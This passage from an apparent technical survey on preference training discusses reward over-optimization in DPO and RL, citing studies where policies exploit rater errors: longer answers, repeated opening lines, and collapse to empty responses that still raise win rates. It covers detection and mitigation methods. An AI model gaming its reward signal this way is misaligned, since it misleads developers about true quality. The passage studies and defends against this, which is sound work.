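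The gold score first rose and then fell with both methods. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - c\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - c\ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ reflects how much quality the policy gains at first, and $c$ reflects how quickly those gains shrink. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2c)$, where it is half of what it would be if it had kept rising at its initial slope. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/c - 1}$.

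Best-of-N selection has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.8 for 5 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it still held for up to 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve to existing data. The exact DPO optimum for best-of-five data at $\beta = 0.1$ matches the best of 41 samples and has a KL divergence of 2.7. A DPO policy can therefore move much further from its starting policy than the few samples per prompt suggest.

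Normal errors alone can't explain the decline, because with them a higher score would always mean higher expected quality, as in the table above. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from the policy moving to responses unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, longer responses may tend to be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data.

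Several of their other results bear on choosing a rater:

- Larger reward models had a smaller $c$, so the policy could gain more quality before the decline.
- Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data made no difference, while four times as much data helped a lot.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy wasn't quicker to exploit the reward model.
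- A KL penalty acted like stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was compared with reward-model score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

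Aouad and colleagues recently returned to a question that this work left open, namely how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 gold-labeled comparisons. Each reward model then selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt on 128 new prompts. The theory behind the experiment predicts that the largest possible gain grows as

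$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, the data can't support any further movement. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by just 40%.

The square-root curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels had no noise. With the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact form remains uncertain. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, so the effect of having more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of having more varied ones. They used best-of-N selection and a reweighting of existing samples that imitates KL-limited reinforcement learning. Because they trained no policies, the formula is only a rough guide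 to how far a DPO policy can safely move and doesn't give a value for $\beta$.

### Over-optimization in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though no reward model scores the policy's output during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss, the squared loss of identity preference optimization and the SLiC hinge loss, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. Humans had labelled the preference pairs, which came from a fixed dataset rather than the policy's own samples.

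Under all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference, peaked and then fell. With a loose constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then got worse as their KL divergence continued to grow. The 1-billion-parameter policy moved furthest and began to decline almost at once. The squared loss, which has a finite target for each pair, kept the policy closer to the reference and made a fall in win rate less likely. The largest policy hardly declined under this loss.

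The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well when win rate replaced gold reward, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them equally well. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, so length bias was not the only cause.

The usual training measurements were of little use for predicting when the win rate would worsen. Within each model size, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implied reward ordered correctly was clearly related to the win rate. The falling probability of chosen responses was not a clear sign of trouble either, because the win rate improved during the first part of that fall and worsened only later.

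Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the data constrain the policy. A dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss compares only the two in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two pairs, one in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely relative to the reference policy. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them satisfies this, but so does one that gives almost all of it to the unrated third response. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

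A policy trained on a rater's labels of its own samples can go wrong even if every label is correct, because it can drift toward responses that no one has scored. Sampling again from the updated policy lets the rater score those responses and mark down the bad ones, if it is still accurate on them.

### Errors that do no harm

So far, every wrong score has counted as a cost. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some wrong scores make no difference and that others speed up training. Their proofs concern policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case they analyze, the upward push on a response is

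$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. A response gains only if it scores above the average, and a common response gains much faster than a rare one.

An error is harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's starting average, because the response won't gain probability anyway. The exception is when the misjudged response is the best one. An error is also harmless if the policy almost never writes the response, but the proof requires the starting probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training runs. An error on a rare response can therefore be harmless in a short run but matter in a long one, as in the rare-error example above.

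An error helps if it gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the initial push, which is a response's probability times its reward above the average, is 0.37 for the mediocre response and only 0.014 for the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre response nearly all the time, and the best response becomes so rare that the policy takes very long to switch to it. If the rater wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

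By the same reasoning, two kinds of scoring error can do harm. If the reward model scores a bad response above the best one, the policy can converge on the bad response. If it scores a common bad response above the average but below the best, that response can delay the policy's improvement, just as the mediocre response did.

Shang and colleagues saw the effect in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for meeting either could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine the outcome.

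The researchers also used the theory to design a new test for raters, harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ordering if every worse response still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. A variant gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the policy is likely to write. To compare the measures, they trained four policies with up to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, using a policy gradient method called RLOO. They treated ArmoRM as the gold rater.

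Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. The theory explains why accuracy poorly predicts reinforcement learning results, but doesn't provide a good replacement.

Parts of the argument should also apply to preference pairs. If the developer pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, a mistake in scoring below-average responses usually changes only which one is rejected, and Pan and colleagues found that this choice matters little. If the developer trains on all pairs, the same mistake produces a mislabeled pair that gets full weight in training. Rare overrated responses are a greater risk than under a policy gradient, because picking the top of N samples makes them up to N times as common among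 the chosen responses as in the policy's output.

Some of the rater's errors could also help the policy. In the example with the mediocre response, five samples include the best response for only 5% of prompts, and the mediocre one becomes the chosen response for 79%. If the rater scores the mediocre response as low as the bad ones, every set without the best response is a tie, and the developer drops it. The remaining pairs all favor the best response, but they come from only 5% of the prompts. It is uncertain whether DPO would learn faster from this small set, since Shang and colleagues trained their models with RLOO and GRPO.

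## Detecting and limiting learned errors

The DPO loss falls whether the policy is learning to write better answers or to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To find out which, the developer has to sample responses at intervals during training and measure them. A few hundred held-out prompts are enough. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint ensures that a change in the scores comes from the policy, not the prompts.

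### What to measure during training

The training rater's average score shows whether the policy is learning the preferences in the pairs, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the responses are better. If the score doesn't rise, the fault is probably in the training setup, such as swapped chosen and rejected labels or a learning rate that is too low.

A second model, from a different family than the reward model, should score the same responses. When the reward model's scores rise but the second model's stall or fall, the policy is probably exploiting errors that only the reward model makes. When both models' scores rise but people prefer the earlier policy's responses, the two models share a bias. Only human comparisons can reveal a shared bias, so the developer needs some at the main checkpoints. At the earlier estimate of $0.67 per label, three opinions on each of 200 pairs cost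 about $400 and measure the win rate to within about 7 percentage points.

Benchmarks with answer keys test knowledge and skills that preference raters may ignore. A drop in scores across many subjects suggests general damage to the model, while a drop in only one suggests that the preference pairs for that subject are scarce or badly labeled.

Some faults show up in simple counts. The developer should track the average response length, the share of responses that are empty and the share that hit the length limit. If the rater's score rises with length, comparing responses of similar length shows how much of the gain remains. To find repeated phrasing, the developer can count three- to five-word sequences that appear in answers to many prompts and compare the counts with the starting policy's. A phrase that has become several times as common is a learned habit, like the repeated opening lines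 in creative writing that a later section describes.

The last measurement is distance from the reference policy. Averaging the log-probability change over $n$ responses sampled from the current policy estimates the KL divergence:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta$$

The responses must be fresh, because the same average over the training pairs doesn't measure this distance and is often negative. If the distance keeps growing while the second rater's score stays flat, the policy is changing without improving, and training has probably gone on too long.

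### Why the training rater can't reveal over-optimization

Training pushes up the reward model's scores, so if the same reward model also judges the win rate, any error that the policy has learned to exploit raises the win rate too, even if true quality falls.

In the previous section's example with normal errors, the top response's average score of 1.64 consisted of 0.82 from quality and 0.82 from error. A second, equally accurate rater with unrelated errors would give the same response 0.82 on average. If the two raters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would give it $0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.82 = 1.23$. The gap between their scores would then measure only half of the error, and none of it if both raters made identical mistakes.

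In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions, with a different LLM judge in each run, and graded the results with GPT-4o-mini. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge scored 33.9, and the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33.8. When GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model family, graded the same responses, the first policy scored 30.8 and the second 33.2. A policy trained with GPT-4o dropped further, from 33.5 to 28.5, even though GPT-4o had graded neither test. A second rater from the same family as the training rater can therefore miss much of the problem.

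### High win rates and failing policies

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this problem for DPO in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used online DPO to train policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The raters ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, through Beaver-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, to three GPT-5 models used as judges. In each setting, the rater used for training also judged the policy's win rate against the SFT model. They separately measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

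Oh and colleagues also compared two ways to choose which response pairs to label. One was random. The other, active selection, picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. These are the harmlessness results with DeBERTa, averaged over three runs:

| Policy | Pair selection | Win rate | Benchmark change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random | 74% | −11.5 |
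| Llama-3.2-3B | Active | 97% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Random | 98% | −5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Active | 97% | −2.1 |
| Gemma-2B | Random | 79% | −12.4 |
| Gemma-2B | Active | 97% | −0.4 |

The paper reports that win rates were often above 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points, but the averages point to a less uniform pattern across runs. For Llama with random selection, the mean and standard deviation imply that two runs had win rates of about 96% and one had about 29%. The benchmark figures are consistent with two losses of about 2 points and one of about 30. If the 30-point loss came from the run with the low win rate, even the weak rater detected that collapse. Qwen3-1.7B is clearer evidence that a high win rate can hide a loss of accuracy, because its win rate was close to 98% in every run while its benchmark accuracy fell by about 5 points.

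A Gemma-2B policy trained with Beaver-7B ended up giving only empty responses on 16 test prompts, yet its win rate with the rater rose from 50% to over 70%. The responses averaged 206 characters at the start, 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300, and all 16 were empty from step 500. An empty answer to a harmful request contains nothing unsafe, which may be why the rater preferred it. Other failures were easy for a reader to spot. For example, a Llama policy trained with DeBERTa answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election had not been rigged.

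Almost the same win rate can accompany a gain or a loss in benchmark accuracy, so a high win rate doesn't prove damage. On the helpfulness prompts, DeBERTa gave the Llama policy a win rate of 96% with random selection, and benchmark accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

Policies can also collapse with a better rater. With Skywork as the rater on general instructions and random selection, all three small policies lost 9 to 10 points on average, again with very large differences between runs. Unstable training is a likely cause. Qwen2.5-7B changed by at most 0.3 points with the GPT-5 raters, but those runs used a fifth of the learning rate, so the better raters may not be the only reason the change was so small.

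Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection. With the GPT-5 raters, Qwen2.5-7B reached win rates of 53% to 58% with random pairs and 49% to 52% with actively selected ones. Each cycle of sampling, selecting and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 with random. The main benefit of active selection was preventing collapses in Gemma-2B on harmlessness, but on general instructions with Skywork, Gemma-2B lost almost as much with it (9.4 points) as without it (9.6). Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so another might do better. For now, the extra time is better used to measure the policy.

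### Controlling length

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a length filter used in a large project. Before filtering, the chosen response was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the filter kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

The trained model wrote much shorter answers, which the developers almost always preferred when reading samples. It scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, where longer working helps. But after a further stage of reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model outperformed one trained without the filter. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that, at 7 billion parameters, shorter answers made better use of that stage's 8,000-token limit. Other models wrote most of the responses in the preference data, so the effect may be larger or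 smaller for a policy's own samples.

A length-controlled loss keeps the long pairs but reduces their influence. Its derivation subtracts a cost of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, then follows the same steps as DPO. The result is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta A + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $A$ is again the policy's shift toward the chosen response and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response that is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with about a quarter of the usual push. One that is 200 tokens shorter starts with 1.8 times the usual push. The policy therefore learns most from answers that won despite being short.

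Liu and colleagues tested a direct length penalty in reinforcement learning on the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini. The penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the medical score from 29.6 to 31.4. However, their test stopped responses at 1,024 tokens, which favors short ones. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 32.2 when responses could run to 8,192 tokens, but 20.8 on a subset of the test with the 1,024-token limit, below the untrained model's 26.6.

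Neither remedy corrects other biases, and Rafailov and colleagues still found over-optimization after correcting for length. The penalty can also be too strong; in DICE, doubling it lowered the win rate. The developer should set the penalty so that answers stay about as long as people want, and exempt tasks that need long worked solutions.

### Dropping doubtful pairs

Requiring a minimum margin between the two responses' scores removes pairs on which a small bias could decide the winner, though a wide margin may itself come from a large rating error. Ettinger and colleagues found that contrast in quality between the responses matters. Their updated pipeline had a better judge and stronger response-writing models but brought no improvement, probably because nearly all the responses were good. Ensuring that the candidates included weaker models' responses raised the average benchmark score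 from 55.4 to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4.

Another way to find doubtful pairs is to look for those on which two raters disagree. Suppose each rater orders 75% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 62.5% of pairs, and 90% of those are in the right order. If they are instead both wrong on 15% of pairs, rather than the 6.25% expected under independence, they agree on 80% of pairs, but only 81% of those are in the right order. Keeping the pairs they agree on therefore improves the labels only to the extent that the raters make different mistakes.

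*Judging the Judges* tested a way to handle disagreement between judges in reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each medical question, the policy generated eight responses, and two judges scored them against a list of criteria. When the two scores for a response differed by more than 30% of the scale, the method gave it the average reward of the other responses, so that response had no effect on the update.

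| Reward | Medical score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek | 30.7 |
| The same average, dropping disagreements | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| The same weighting, dropping disagreements | 36.4 |

Plain averaging did worse than the better judge alone, while dropping cases where the judges disagreed improved results for both pairs of judges. Confidence weighting gives a judge's mark less weight when the judge spreads its probabilities over several marks. The best combination also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the responses, scoring 35.5 against 33.2 for the best single judge.

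The size of the benefit is uncertain. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the score on a subset of the test was 31.4 with no responses dropped, 33.0 with 5% dropped, and 27.3 with a looser threshold that dropped 2%. Dropping 2% of responses is unlikely to do that much harm, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the pattern. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek was used only for filtering, the score rose by 0.3 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best combination scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, which is not a significant difference over five runs.

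In further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped a quarter of the responses because the two judges disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher mark in 99.6% of these cases. One dropped response argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, which the criteria explicitly ruled out. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. DeepSeek had correctly detected the fault, but the filter discarded the example, which is a particular concern for safety data.

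A rater that is equally lenient toward every response still ranks them in the same order. A developer using DPO should therefore keep pairs when the raters agree on which response is better, even if their marks are far apart, and drop pairs when they disagree, even if their marks are close. People can then label some of the dropped pairs, especially those about safety.

### Conservative scoring

Averaging lets high scores from some reward models outweigh a low score from another. Suppose three reward models give one response 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, and another 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Ranking by the average favors the first response, 1.1 to 0.9, while ranking by the lowest score favors the second, 0.8 to −0.5. Before comparing scores across reward models, the developer has to subtract each model's average score for the prompt and put the scores on a common scale.

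*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* builds the same caution into training. It considers a family of plausible reward models $r_k$, such as those that fit the human labels well enough, and trains the policy to improve as much as possible under the least favorable one. With the usual penalty for drift, the goal is roughly

$$\max_\pi\;\min_k\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_k]\Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

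Conservative scoring, which uses the lowest score from several reward models, is most useful against rare, very large errors. If a reward model badly overrates 1% of responses, 98% of 400-response candidate sets contain at least one of them. If a second reward model makes equally frequent but independent errors, only 4% of sets contain a response that both overrate. The benefit disappears if both learned the same mistake from the same data. The method also penalizes good but unusual responses that one model underrates. Using the lowest score to pick the rejected response increases the risk of error, because a single reward model's mistake is enough to reject a good answer. A safer rule requires the chosen response's lowest score to exceed the rejected response's highest.

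### Correcting for random label errors

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, from both people and language models. If the errors are random flips, a developer can change the loss instead of dropping pairs. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the DPO loss on a pair in its stated order, $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss with the order reversed, and $\varepsilon$ for the share of flipped labels. Label-smoothed DPO uses

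$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'$$

Label smoothing treats each label as probably right. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the loss on a pair is lowest at $\beta A = 1.1$, so the policy stops separating the two responses at that point, even if the rater always gives the same label. Smoothing therefore limits overconfidence, but it doesn't recover what the policy would have learned from clean labels.

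Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do that by subtracting the reversed loss:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a 25% flip rate, this is $1.5\,\mathcal{L} - 0.5\,\mathcal{L}'$. To see why it works, call the loss on the true order $T$ and the loss on the false order $F$. The label is right 75% of the time and wrong 25% of the time, so the average is

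$$0.75\,(1.5\,T - 0.5\,F) + 0.25\,(1.5\,F - 0.5\,T) = T$$

The effects of flipped labels cancel on average, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given, but training needs more data. In the simplified setting that Chowdhury and colleagues analyze, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ requires about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 4 times as many at a 25% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

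The corrected loss was tested by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the corrected loss reached a reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the SFT model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing.

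The correction depends on every pair having the same chance of a flip, whatever the responses contain. A biased rater breaks that condition. Suppose its only mistake is to prefer the longer response, and this reverses the order in exactly 25% of pairs. Those pairs are mislabeled every time and the rest never are, so the formula has no random errors to average out. At the start of training, the corrected loss doubles ordinary DPO's gradient on every pair, including the mislabeled ones, while label smoothing halves it. Neither changes the gradient's direction, so the policy still learns to write longer answers. A separate flip rate for each pair could help, but estimating those rates requires knowing where the rater goes wrong.

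A frozen rater always gives a pair the same label, which creates another problem. As the policy learns the pair, $\mathcal{L}$ approaches zero while $\mathcal{L}'$ keeps growing, so the corrected loss falls without limit and keeps changing the policy. The flip rate is also easy to overestimate. In the example with normal errors, a rater that was 75% accurate on random pairs labeled 92% of the training pairs correctly, so the correct $\varepsilon$ would be 0.08 rather than 0.25.

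The corrected loss is therefore better suited to the earlier step of training a reward model on human labels, because errors in those labels are more often random. In the film-review test, PPO reached 0.94 when the reward model was trained with the corrected loss and 0.78 when it was trained with the ordinary loss.

### When to stop

Early stopping keeps the policy from moving toward responses on which the rater is unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues' loosely constrained runs often peaked within a quarter of a pass over the data, but Ettinger and colleagues found that the best stopping point depends on the task. In their runs, scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising when the others began to fall. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the number of pairs and the learning rate, and chose the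 final checkpoint by its benchmark scores, response length and the quality of sampled answers.

A practical rule is to save about ten checkpoints and stop when the second rater's win rate has not improved for two checkpoints in a row, or when benchmark accuracy falls by more than it normally varies between runs. The training rater's score should not affect the decision. Picking the best of ten noisy results exaggerates the gain, so the developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. With 400 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look almost 4 points better than it is.

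Stopping training early can't remove a bias that the policy learns at the start, as small policies seem to do with length. The developer has to change the preference pairs or the rater instead.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rater's score rises, second rater's doesn't | The policy exploits errors specific to the training rater | Human comparison of old and new responses | Return to an earlier checkpoint; keep only pairs on which both raters agree |
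| Both raters' scores rise, but people prefer the old responses | A bias that both raters share | Look for a common feature in the responses that people reject | Add human labels; balance that feature across chosen and rejected responses |
| Score and length rise together | Length bias | Compare responses of similar length | Length filter or length-controlled loss |
| One phrase becomes much more common | The rater favors the phrase | Remove the phrase from responses and score them again | Balance the phrase across chosen and rejected responses |
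| Benchmarks fall and responses are empty or off-topic | Collapse from a weak rater or unstable training | Repeat with another random seed and a lower learning rate | Return to an earlier checkpoint; replace the rater if the collapse recurs |
| Distance from the reference policy grows, but quality doesn't | Too much training | Compare earlier checkpoints on new prompts | Stop earlier or raise β |
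| People often reverse the labels, with no visible pattern | Random label errors | Check whether errors vary with length, topic or style | Relabel the pairs, or use the corrected loss to train the reward model |

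## When rater quality limits what training achieves

A better rater costs more to train or run, and it helps only if the current one limits what the policy learns. Measuring how much it helps requires changing only the rater while keeping the prompts, policy and training settings fixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using LLM judges and policies of several sizes on short-story writing, a task with no answer key.

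### Larger judges trained better policies

All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The gold rater was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues then had it label about 22,000 more pairs and used those labels to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These smaller judges therefore learned to imitate the gold rater rather than to predict votes directly.

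Each judge served as the frozen rater for online DPO on policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the trainer dropped the pair. The main runs used $\beta = 0.02$ and lasted about 460 steps. The gold rater compared stories from every tenth step.

The results are Elo ratings, the scale that chess uses. A policy that leads another by $d$ points should win a comparison with probability

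$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for 400.

When a 4B policy was trained with judges that gave only a verdict, a run's five best snapshots had an average rating of 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. At those ratings, the policy trained with the 14B judge should beat the one trained with the 4B judge about 72% of the time. Larger judges therefore kept helping up to 14B, three and a half times the policy's size.

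A formula fitted to all 16 runs in the main comparison estimates that doubling the size of a verdict-only judge adds 136 points and doubling the size of the policy adds 176. Because the formula has six coefficients, it summarizes these runs but is a weak basis for predicting others. An 8B policy with a 4B judge also scored higher (1645) than a 4B policy with an 8B judge (1513). The larger judge may still be the better choice, because it uses compute only during training, while a larger policy needs more compute every time someone uses it.

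Training the judge for the task also mattered. A 4B policy's rating peaked at 476 with an untrained 4B judge and at 961 with a trained one. These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so only the difference between them is meaningful.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds of judge at each size. They trained the verdict-only judge, which names the better story immediately, by supervised fine-tuning on the gold rater's verdicts. They trained the reasoning judge, which writes an analysis first, with GRPO, rewarding correct final verdicts. GRPO raised the 4B reasoning judge's agreement with the gold rater from 60.0% to 83.2%, while fine-tuning on a 32B model's written reasoning reached only 64.7%. At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate than the verdict-only judge on a fixed set of human-written stories.

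In training, the order usually reversed, and the verdict-only judge produced the better policy. The table shows that policy's lead over the one trained with the reasoning judge, based on the best snapshot from each run.

| Policy | Judge | Lead with verdict-only judge, Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
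| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Verdict-only judges did better in seven of eight settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Three of the intervals include zero, and the intervals cover only the noise in the gold rater's comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so the effect of the random seed on the ratings is unknown.

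A related test used several checkpoints of one 4B reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy was 59.7% at the start of its training, 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the step-250 checkpoint trained a better policy than the step-300 one. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and this too is a single comparison. The result is a reason to try more than one checkpoint of a judge, but it is weak evidence that the last three points of accuracy made the policy worse.

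A more accurate judge can train a worse policy because its accuracy is measured on a fixed set of human-written stories, while in training it rates the policy's stories, which change at every step. In one 4B run, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. This is the over-optimization described in earlier sections, and it was more severe with reasoning judges. Policies trained with them lost an average of 130 points between the peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for verdict-only judges.

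Larger policies also peaked earlier under a 4B reasoning judge. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best when training ended. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies did not exploit the reward model sooner, but they measured progress by KL divergence from the starting policy instead of by training steps. Both results can hold if larger policies move further from the starting policy with each step.

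Which pairs a judge gets wrong matters too. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss on a correctly labeled pair and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss with the label reversed, the mistake changes the gradient by

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}' - \nabla\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\nabla A$$

where $A$ is the policy's shift toward the better response. The change depends on what distinguishes the two stories. Two judges with the same number of mistakes can therefore push the policy in different directions, and a judge whose fewer mistakes all favor one habit can do more damage than a judge with more scattered ones. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, since they didn't have the measurements on individual pairs to test it.

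The comparison can't establish that written reasoning caused the worse results, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, even though their judges had no special training for the task. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique usually trained the better policy.

### Doubts about the gold rater

The gold rater was also a verdict-only Qwen3 judge, trained on votes. The verdict-only training judges were trained by the same method on the gold rater's labels, so they may share some of its errors. If they do, the gold rater would overrate the policies trained with those judges.

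Raychev and colleagues checked this with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, in two setups: a 4B policy trained with 4B judges and a 4B policy trained with 14B judges. In each setup, they compared stories from the best snapshots on 40 prompts. Stories from policies trained with the verdict-only judge won 17 comparisons in the 4B-judge setup and 25 in the 14B-judge setup, or 42 of 80 overall. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 63%, and the researchers call the check inconclusive.

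The second judge's results are inconclusive about which format is better, but they evidently show a much smaller advantage than the gold rater's, or none. Leads of 135 and 269 Elo points should produce about 60 wins in 80, or 75%, which is well outside the interval. The second judge's results are not definitive either, because it used different criteria and came from the same model family, and no people compared the stories.

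Reading the stories also shows that, in the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of those from the verdict-only run's best snapshot had the same opening line. A judge that sees two stories at a time can't penalize a line for appearing in a thousand others, so nothing in this setup discouraged the repetition. The gold rater can't detect it either, so a policy with one opening line could still earn a high rating. Counting repeated phrases across prompts would have exposed the problem.

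The finding that larger judges helped is therefore fairly secure, at least by the gold rater's standard, and more certain than the finding that verdict-only judges train better policies. The effect of judge size was large and appeared with both kinds of judge, although the 8B reasoning judge slightly outperformed the 14B one.

### When the training settings are the limit

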